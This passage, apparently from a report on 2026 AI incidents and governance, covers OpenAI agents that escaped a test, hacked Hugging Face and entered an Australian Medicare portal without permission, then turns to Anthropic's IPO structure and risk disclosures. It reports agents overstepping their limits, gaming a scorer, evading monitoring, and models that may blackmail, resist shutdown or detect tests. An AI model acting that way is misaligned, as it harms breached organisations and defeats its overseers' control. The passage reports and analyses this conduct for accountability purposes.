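Hugging Face detected the attack first, but accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its own role. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says in its technical report that it received its own alert six days after the break-in ended, and that its investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials and had seen an OpenAI address in its investigation.

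In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled the July outage did not understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signs.

The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, which partly excuses the escape. The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on the test. OpenAI later found that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

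Outsiders know about most of these failures because OpenAI published them.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. It was much slower to report a breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gathering data on health spending entered a government portal for Medicare statistics without permission. The agent opened private files containing general Medicare data, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's review found that the agent had not reached patients' records, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

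Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach based on government documents released in November. OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. It told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public inbox for tip-offs. Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week earlier, but it is unclear whether he knew of the breach at the time.

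The 55 days show that OpenAI's monitoring was weak. The 29 days are more damaging because the company already knew what had happened and which government to contact.

OpenAI has some excuses. The harm was small, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese himself called the hack minor. OpenAI was also searching through millions of old test and training runs that summer, and it notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, according to California's lawsuit, as reported by Inc. Russia. A backlog would explain some of the delay, but it would hardly explain why OpenAI chose the inbox it did.

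The Medicare case is probably better evidence of how OpenAI behaves when it alone knows about a breach. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly and had an OpenAI address in its records, so OpenAI could not have stayed silent for long. The Australian government apparently did not know about the breach until it received the email.

### How other developers disclosed their cases

Anthropic, Meta and Google also had incidents to report. The table compares how each case came out.

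| Case | When it became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare | September | OpenAI emailed the government 12 weeks after the breach |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Anthropic announced it |
| Meta | 5 August | Meta announced it |
| Google | September | Google disclosed it after a press report |

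Anthropic said that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta also said its systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have.

Anthropic and Meta did better than Google on this criterion because they did not wait for a journalist to publish first. But their announcements came nine and fifteen days after OpenAI's admission. That admission may have prompted them to search their own records or to publish what they already knew, and the dates do not show which. The difference matters because a company that learns of an incident on 28 July and announces it on 30 July has behaved much better than one that has known since May.

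Incident counts are no better for ranking companies. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had published only 27 cases when the state sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Losing control of an agent does not always mean a successful attack, so the other 50 or more may include minor events. A competitor that reports only three incidents may define them more narrowly.

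### What outsiders could investigate

OpenAI let two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist work at its offices for six days. The three visitors took no payment. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited them back twice and supplied more data when the visitors found gaps.

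But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues describe a slightly longer official period, starting on 26 June, though nearly all their data came from 7 July onwards. They agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled its own investigation. They therefore could not say whether OpenAI should have stopped the test in June, one of the most important questions about its conduct.

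OpenAI could also remove any confidential information from the investigators' report, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They noted one such cut, about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model behind the attack. They could not run that model themselves, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on that model. Wijk and colleagues found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

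The investigators' report is still useful. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to look up answers, while the investigators concluded that the agents focused more on the scorer. This small difference suggests that the investigators did more than repeat the company's account.

METR wants future investigators to have much deeper access, so that they can run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested making it compulsory after serious incidents.

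Inc. Russia reports that in November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that will give METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. However, Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

### What OpenAI gave up

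On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI says the work on safeguards came at "significant cost", but it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so customers did not wait long for a new model.

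OpenAI also changed its emergency rules. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to California's complaint, this rule did not work well on 20 September, when an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in.

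Either the alert belonged to the most severe class and OpenAI broke its new rule less than a month after publishing it, or OpenAI had defined that class too narrowly to cover an escape to the internet. California has not yet proved the allegation.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. By 25 September it had stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

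OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision delayed a new model by weeks rather than ending the line. The cost may still have been large. If annual revenue was $50 billion and the new model would have raised it by 5%, each month of delay cost about:

$50 billion × 0.05 ÷ 12 = $208 million

The 5% is an assumption, but even a tenth of that amount would show more restraint than an apology. California's attorney general and several senators were investigating OpenAI when it shelved the model, which also makes it harder to credit the company with restraint.

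Anthropic also accepted disruption to its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

### Investigations in the United States

State attorneys general were among the first to act. On 3 August, fifteen of them demanded answers about what the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight and transparency". OpenAI had admitted its role two weeks earlier, so the claim of a complete lack of transparency was too strong.

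In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, as Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, due on 1 October, and called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the behaviour. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate queries from senators of both parties.

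The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, is weaker evidence of a reaction to the attack. It covers Anthropic and other developers as well as OpenAI, and Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

California has gone furthest. Its November lawsuit asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the company and its foundation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be:

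80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The court might count differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled, which could make the total much larger. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either order could cost OpenAI far more than $400,000.

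The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The other developers' incidents support OpenAI's complaint that the suit singles it out, but they are not evidence against the charge that it ignored its own alerts.

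### Australia's response

OpenAI apologised to Australia in late September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee and described new safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

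The committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair then wrote jointly to Albanese. They asked for independent audits of leading developers and clear deadlines for reporting incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review. It plans a new regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and will consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious breaches by AI systems. Developers will have to report incidents within a set time, and those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Without it, a company that expects punishment for every incident it reports has a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

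OpenAI will probably face no penalty in Australia. Its agent broke no existing law, according to HeadTopics, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome a legal duty to report. They could have reported promptly without one, but it would also bind competitors that would rather not report.

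### Did customers leave?

OpenAI's business kept growing after the attack. On 13 August The Business Times put OpenAI's annual revenue, projected from recent sales, at more than $40 billion. ChatGPT's reported weekly users also rose through September. On 29 September Axios reported that annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, but that figure came from unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it.

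The $70 billion is hard to reconcile with Gupta's later report of $50 billion at the end of November, after two months of almost no growth. Either the two figures measure different things or at least one is wrong. Even the lower figure implies that revenue rose between mid-August and the end of September.

That rise doesn't show that customers were indifferent, because a company can lose cautious customers and still grow if it gains more elsewhere. Businesses with annual contracts could not all leave within weeks, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in early September gave people a new reason to buy. Some customers may have disliked what happened at Hugging Face but seen no better choice, since Anthropic, Meta and Google had incidents of their own.

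Most customers also had little reason to fear for themselves. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products, and about 95% of the agents behind it ran on a model OpenAI never planned to sell. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked some of the public version's safeguards. A leak of ChatGPT conversations would have tested customers' loyalty much more.

The stall in October and November is inconclusive too. Worried customers might have held back, but OpenAI had also shelved the model it planned to sell that October. Evidence from individual customers would separate these explanations better than total revenue, especially if large businesses recorded why they cancelled or declined to renew.

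## Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* describes the sale as the first by a major developer of frontier models. SpaceX, which included xAI, had sold shares in June, but its buyers were paying mostly for rockets and satellites. Anthropic's investors had to decide what to pay for a company that gave them almost no say and had warned them that it might put its mission before their returns.

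### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October and later amended, divides the company's stock into five classes. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
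| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. New share issues cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%.

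The founders hold more than half of the general vote but own a much smaller share of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, or about 1.7 billion together, including some stock options. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the founders own about a tenth of Anthropic.

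Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author but links its figures to the final prospectus. Neither company can use those shares in the general vote.

### Removing a director

If the trustees decide that one of their four directors has become too willing to approve risky releases, they can remove that director and elect another, and neither the founders nor the public can outvote them. However, Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If the trust could not get that approval and the seat stayed empty, the board would have three directors elected by the trust and three elected by the general vote.

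The founders control the other three seats. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can elect or remove those directors even if every other shareholder objects. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes, so the public's votes could matter. On a yes-or-no vote, this can happen only if a founder abstains or has left.

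Removing the chief executive is harder. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade its four directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. Four of the seven votes are enough for an ordinary board decision. But OpenAI's board also had enough votes to remove Sam Altman in 2023, and it lost because the staff sided with him.

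### Delaying a model

Now suppose Amodei wants to hold back a finished model for three months because its safety tests look doubtful. Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from October's sales, was $81 billion. If the new model would have raised that by a tenth, the delay would cost:

$81 billion × 0.10 × 3 ÷ 12 = $2.0 billion

If Anthropic's chief executive decided not to release a model, public shareholders could not overrule him. They cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes, and as a public benefit corporation Anthropic may weigh its mission against their returns. A majority of directors could order him to release the model, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace the directors it had elected.

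The result is less certain if Amodei wants to release the model and the trustees want to wait. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, he needs the trust's approval only if his case rests largely on competitors' risks. Otherwise, the trustees would have to work through the directors, which could take weeks, and by then the model might be public.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found that Anthropic's prospectus did not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. At OpenAI, by contrast, a written agreement allows a safety committee to halt a release.

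Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They could press for a delay, but the clearest way to get one is still for Amodei to want it.

### Overruling the trust

The trust has a majority on the board, but the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The employees vote through Class E, where their voting power depends almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity.

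This gives employees a formal role in disputes over control. It also means the trust is safest when founders and employees disagree. If both groups wanted to release a model and only the trustees objected, the trustees could replace directors for a while but would probably lose in the end.

Weighting votes by charitable pledges favours people who have given up some personal gain, but they still have a financial motive because a higher share price means more money for the charities they chose. The founders have the same mixed incentives. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but at the offer price of $83, the remaining 20% of a holding of 242 million shares would still be worth about $4 billion.

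Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties. An outside investor therefore could not take control by buying shares, but a mistake in the design would also be hard to correct.

### When the founders leave

The founders' voting power can end. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them.

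That process would start only after five of the seven founders had left. Until then, each departure gives the remaining founders more power. When only three remain, any two of them can decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote, so control is much narrower than in the group of seven that investors saw in the prospectus.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders alone will elect the three general directors. Anthropic will also divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so investors could not replace every director at a single meeting. The trust's share does not expire. Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic after the Class F share is gone, because the founders and employees who could have overruled it will have lost their special votes.

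The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Anthropic has prepared for the possibility that the trust loses its share. According to KSL, even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, the directors would have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. How strictly they did so would depend on who the directors were.

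### What Anthropic told buyers about the risks

Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages on risk, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Many of the risks are ordinary, such as competition and the cost of computing, but others are unusual for a company selling shares.

Anthropic warned that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", including by taking harmful actions. According to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had already broken into other organisations' systems. One model gained administrator access, changed settings and read someone's private information.

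Press accounts disagree about the warning in Anthropic's IPO filing that its AI could blackmail humans. NDTV reports that some models have already shown similar behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* says the warning is about future systems and that Anthropic was not alleging that Claude behaves this way now. An investor estimating the chance of a scandal would want to know which account is right.

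Anthropic wrote in a draft of its prospectus that models may realise when they are being tested, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. This may matter more than the draft's more dramatic admissions, because outsiders rely on these assessments when they read a system card or a Risk Report. The limitation therefore also applies to most of the safety evidence that Anthropic publishes.

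Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against, IBTimes Australia reports, citing The Wall Street Journal. Customers might also sue over harm done by an agent they had set up and supervised themselves, and the law on such cases is unsettled.

Without insurance, the company would have to pay for the damage itself, but its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, so an accident that did $3 trillion of damage would cost shareholders no more than one that did $1.4 trillion. The victims or governments would bear the rest. The share price can therefore reflect investors' fear of a serious accident, but it would hardly differ if they feared a far worse one. Thezvi makes a similar point, that Anthropic's bonds and shares would perform identically if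 AI killed everyone.

Two months before the prospectus, Amodei had published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Thezvi reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators but not to slowing down alone. Thezvi also says the core of Anthropic's business plan is using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. That fits Anthropic's decision in February to withdraw its promise to pause, but an investor who had read only Amodei's essay might have expected more restraint.

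**Mission before profit.** Anthropic warned that its public benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a passage from the draft about decisions that may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Companies often defend costly decisions by arguing that they will pay off eventually, but Anthropic told investors that some of its decisions might never pay off.

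It gave them little help in judging how often that would happen. Anthropic did not disclose what it spends on safety research, but it did report that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research during one week in July. One week is a small sample, and the figure depends on what the company counts as safety work.

Thezvi thinks Anthropic tried to look like a normal company by playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The length of the risk section does not disprove this, because readers of all 93 pages still cannot tell which risks Anthropic's leaders consider likely.

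### Governance as a number

Few investors will follow all these rules, but some analysts reduce them to a score. In June 2026, before the share structure was public, PitchBook (2026) rated Anthropic out of 10 on five factors and weighted the results:

0.20 × 6.5 + 0.25 × 9.2 + 0.15 × 8.0 + 0.20 × 8.0 + 0.20 × 9.0 = 8.2

Governance got 8.0 and counted for 20% of the total. PitchBook thought the prospectus could move that score anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of the five. At the bottom of the range, the total would be:

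8.2 − 0.20 × (8.0 − 5.5) = 7.7

At the top of the range, the overall score would be 8.3. The worst governance outcome that PitchBook considered would lower Anthropic's score by half a point out of 10. A two-point fall in the factor that scored 9.2 would have the same effect, because that factor has a weight of 25%. Governance matters in this model, but a very strong business can easily make up for weak governance.

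PitchBook considered Anthropic's structure simpler than OpenAI's, but gave a wide range because it did not yet know whether the Amodeis would get founder control or whether the trust would keep its status. The prospectus later showed that all seven founders share control and that the trust still elects most of the board.

Even with those answers, the new score would depend on what the scorer wants from governance. A fund manager who wants to be able to replace bad directors would mark Anthropic down for founder control, while someone who fears that shareholders would force out a cautious chief executive would mark it up. PitchBook scored governance for investors, so its 8.0 does not measure how well the structure protects anyone else.

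### Objections from two directions

Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, according to Lichtenberg, yet Anthropic told Class A holders that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote. KSL notes that staggered boards also run against the trend among large American companies, most of which now elect all their directors every year.

The case against founder control is that nobody can correct a founder who is wrong. The Straits Times cites Meta, which resisted shareholders' proposals on policy issues for years and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety. Those shareholders lacked the votes to pass their proposals, though they may have been right about the risk to both children and their own money.

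Like SpaceX, Anthropic is exempt from some stock exchange rules on independence, in its case because the trust controls the board. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, which also gets advance notice when the trust appoints a trustee. The notice doesn't give the committee a veto, but it gives Amodei, a founder, time to object to someone who is supposed to supervise the company.

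SOC Investment Group had objected to omissions in SpaceX's filing, and Anthropic's first public filing also had gaps. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that the filing lacked third-quarter results and left the table of contractual obligations blank. An amendment on 2 November filled in most of the missing figures, including $895.4 billion of obligations, which gave investors about two and a half weeks to consider them before the sale. National Law Review suggested that the quarterly accounts might not have been ready, and did not accuse Anthropic of hiding bad results.

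Other critics worry that the trust is too weak or has the wrong members. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees. One seat was empty at the time of the listing. The four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

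Thezvi concludes that the four trustees are a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The criticism is fair on expertise, since none of them made his name in AI safety research. However, trustees have to choose directors who will ask the right questions, not evaluate models themselves, and people with experience of running large institutions may choose well.

The founders respond that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They can point out that seven people share power, whereas Elon Musk alone controls SpaceX, and that the trust limits their power. They also argue that the market will reward safe and reliable systems, so capability and safety reinforce each other.

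That last argument supports the structure less than it seems to. If safety were always profitable, ordinary shareholders would want it too, and Anthropic would not need to protect itself from them. The structure is useful only when safety costs investors money, and the public has not yet seen how the founders would act in a large conflict between safety and profit while their own fortunes are in listed shares.

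### Lenders and suppliers

A lender earns only the agreed interest, however well the company does, so it cares less than a shareholder does about growth and more about whether the company will have cash when payments fall due. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, the category that cautious lenders such as insurers generally prefer. Its junior debt, which is repaid after other loans if the company fails, was trading at a yield of about 8.5%.

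Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, has agreed to finance some of Anthropic's rent for chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the interest compounds instead of being due in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe:

$42 billion × 1.09⁵ = $64.6 billion

These rates suggest that lenders see a real chance of not being repaid. They do not show whether the trust worries lenders, because a rating or an interest rate combines every reason a borrower might fail to pay. Anthropic's enormous computing bills are an obvious reason.

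Google's shares give it no say over when Anthropic releases a model, but its contract could still put pressure on the company. Rijo also found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic delayed a model so long that it missed a target, it could lose access to some of that money just when its sales were weak. Zinner cautions that nobody has shown that a supplier has used such rights to pressure Anthropic.

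The listing eased this kind of pressure. Several suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the year after September, so it could afford the $2 billion delay in the earlier example many times over.

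Anthropic's financial position is less comfortable over a longer period, because its obligations of $895.4 billion equal 11 years of revenue at October's rate. It can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly, which depends on releasing better models. The contracts the founders have signed may therefore push them to release models faster, even though they have protected themselves from shareholders who might demand this.

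### What investors paid

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors asked for several times the number on offer, so the company raised the price and the size of the sale. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026) gives the final terms as 980 million shares at $83, or $81.3 billion in total. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares and Anthropic sold the rest.

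| | Price per share |
|---|---|
| Target range | $70 to $78 |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 |
| Close, 20 November | $88.91 |

Investors who bought at the offer price were up 17% after one day and 7% after two. Those who bought at the first trade had lost a fifth of their money by the close of the second day. On 20 November the shares fell almost to the offer price, then recovered slightly.

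The sale succeeded even though the share prices of chipmakers and cloud companies had been falling for weeks. Anthropic had just reported that its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, but that it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the second quarter.

### Why demand does not put a price on governance

*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) had predicted that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. The $83 price was above the target range, but investors could still have applied a governance discount if they also expected rapid growth. Without the unusual structure, they might have paid more, say $87, or less, say $80, if they valued the trust as protection against a reckless release.

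Either effect would be hard to detect because the early price swings were so large. A governance discount of 5% would be worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but the shares lost 20% between the first trade and the close a day later, even though the voting rules and the trust had not changed.

Buyers also had few alternatives. Investors who wanted shares in a company devoted to frontier AI could not buy OpenAI's and could buy xAI's only as part of SpaceX. People may accept terms they dislike when there is only one product of its kind. Suppliers had their own reasons to invest, since their money helps a large customer pay its bills.

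Research on other companies is only slightly more conclusive. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, tracks American companies that list with more than one class of share. According to Lichtenberg, Ritter found that technology companies listed since 1980 with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

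This is good evidence that unequal voting rights do not usually ruin investors in technology companies, but not that they cause high returns. Founders with an exceptional business can insist on keeping control because investors will buy anyway, so the best companies may be more likely to have unequal voting rights. A few enormous successes can also greatly raise average returns.

High returns after a listing also don't rule out a discount at the listing, because returns only measure how the price changes afterwards. If investors pay $90 instead of $100 for a share because they distrust the company's founders, and the founders then behave well, the price can rise to $100 without any improvement in the business.

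Anthropic also differs from most of Ritter's companies because its trustees have no financial stake in it, and they elect most of a board that may legally accept lower profits. Founders with special votes usually want their company to make money, even if they disagree with investors about how. Results from companies run by such founders are therefore a poor guide to what investors should pay for Anthropic's shares.

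As with SpaceX, a sudden price move after news about governance alone would be better evidence. The trust might unexpectedly replace a director, for example. A model delay would be harder to interpret because investors would also learn that the model had a problem.

The publication of the share structure might have been such a test, but the news came out gradually. The Information reported parts of it in September, Reuters published more on 28 September, and the full prospectus followed four weeks later. By then investors had had time to adjust. Thezvi reports that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% on its third-quarter results, so the method can work when the news is sudden.

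Alphabet, Google's parent company, has listed both voting and non-voting shares, and the gap between their prices shows roughly what a vote is worth to investors. The same comparison will not be possible for Anthropic. Its Class N shares have the same claim on profits as Class A and no general vote, but they generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, so they will not have a market price of their own.

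Fund managers could answer the question more directly by disclosing whether the founders' votes or the trust led them to buy fewer shares or none. The banks that ran the sale probably heard some of these reasons from investors but have little incentive to publish them.

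## Why the three audiences weigh the same criteria differently

After the attack on Hugging Face, investors, regulators and the public could all read much the same reports about OpenAI. California sued the company, millions of people kept using ChatGPT, and OpenAI went on asking investors to value it at more than $1 trillion. Audiences that believe the same facts can still react differently because they have different things to lose, see different evidence and have different powers.

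### What a shareholder can lose

Because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, they can gain from a risk that leaves the world worse off. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could release a model now or spend three more months testing it. Releasing it now would bring an extra $10 billion in profit, but also a 1% chance of an accident that does $3 trillion of damage. The company would lose its entire $500 billion paying for the damage, and other people would bear the remaining $2.5 trillion.

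| | Gain | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $10 billion | 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion | +$5 billion |
| Everyone else | None | 1% × $2.5 trillion = $25 billion | −$25 billion |
| Together | $10 billion | $30 billion | −$20 billion |

Shareholders who cared only about money would want the release, although on average it would leave the world $20 billion worse off. Telling them more about the danger wouldn't help, because in this example they already know the odds. (The table leaves out what customers gain from having the model three months sooner, which could be a lot.)

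The conflict disappears if the company can pay for all the damage an accident causes. If the damage were $500 billion, shareholders would bear all of it, so they would weigh the risk the same way everyone else does. Investors therefore have good reason to care about fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

The usual reply is that many investors own the whole market. Take a pension fund that holds 1% of every listed company, and suppose that $1 trillion of the remaining damage falls on other listed companies. The fund's share of the extra profit is $100 million. Its expected loss on the developer is $50 million, and its expected loss on the other companies is:

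1% × 1% × $1 trillion = $100 million

The fund would lose $50 million on average, so it should want the extra testing, but a founder with nearly all his wealth in the developer should want the release.

This reply is good but incomplete. The fund would change its decision only if more than $500 billion of the damage reached other listed companies, and even then it would ignore losses to people and governments. A death reduces the fund's value only if it affects some company's profits.

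The largest investors of this kind also haven't behaved as the argument predicts. They own part of nearly everything, so they should be among the most worried. But Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) reports that support for proposals on AI's energy use and climate has declined amid a political backlash, and that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back too. They may think the risks are small, or that pressing companies on such matters isn't worth the effort.

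They also have little voting power where founders hold shares with extra votes. Alphabet (2026) told shareholders that BlackRock had 6.1% of its ordinary voting shares but only 2.5% of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had 52.7% of the votes.

### How shareholders voted on AI

Votes at annual meetings record investors' views more directly than share prices do. Shareholders can propose resolutions, usually to request a report or a change in the company's governance. Alphabet and Meta develop frontier models, while Amazon and Microsoft own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

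Shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta got 21.4% of the vote on average in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote.

Much of the opposition at Alphabet and Meta comes from founders whose shares carry ten votes each. Meta's vote of 27 May 2026 on the data it uses for AI shows how much difference this makes. The proposal asked for a report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop AI. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives 503.7 million votes for it and 4,446.9 million against, so 10.2% supported it. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post, puts Mark Zuckerberg's own votes at 3,418.9 million. If he cast all of them against the proposal, support among the other shareholders was:

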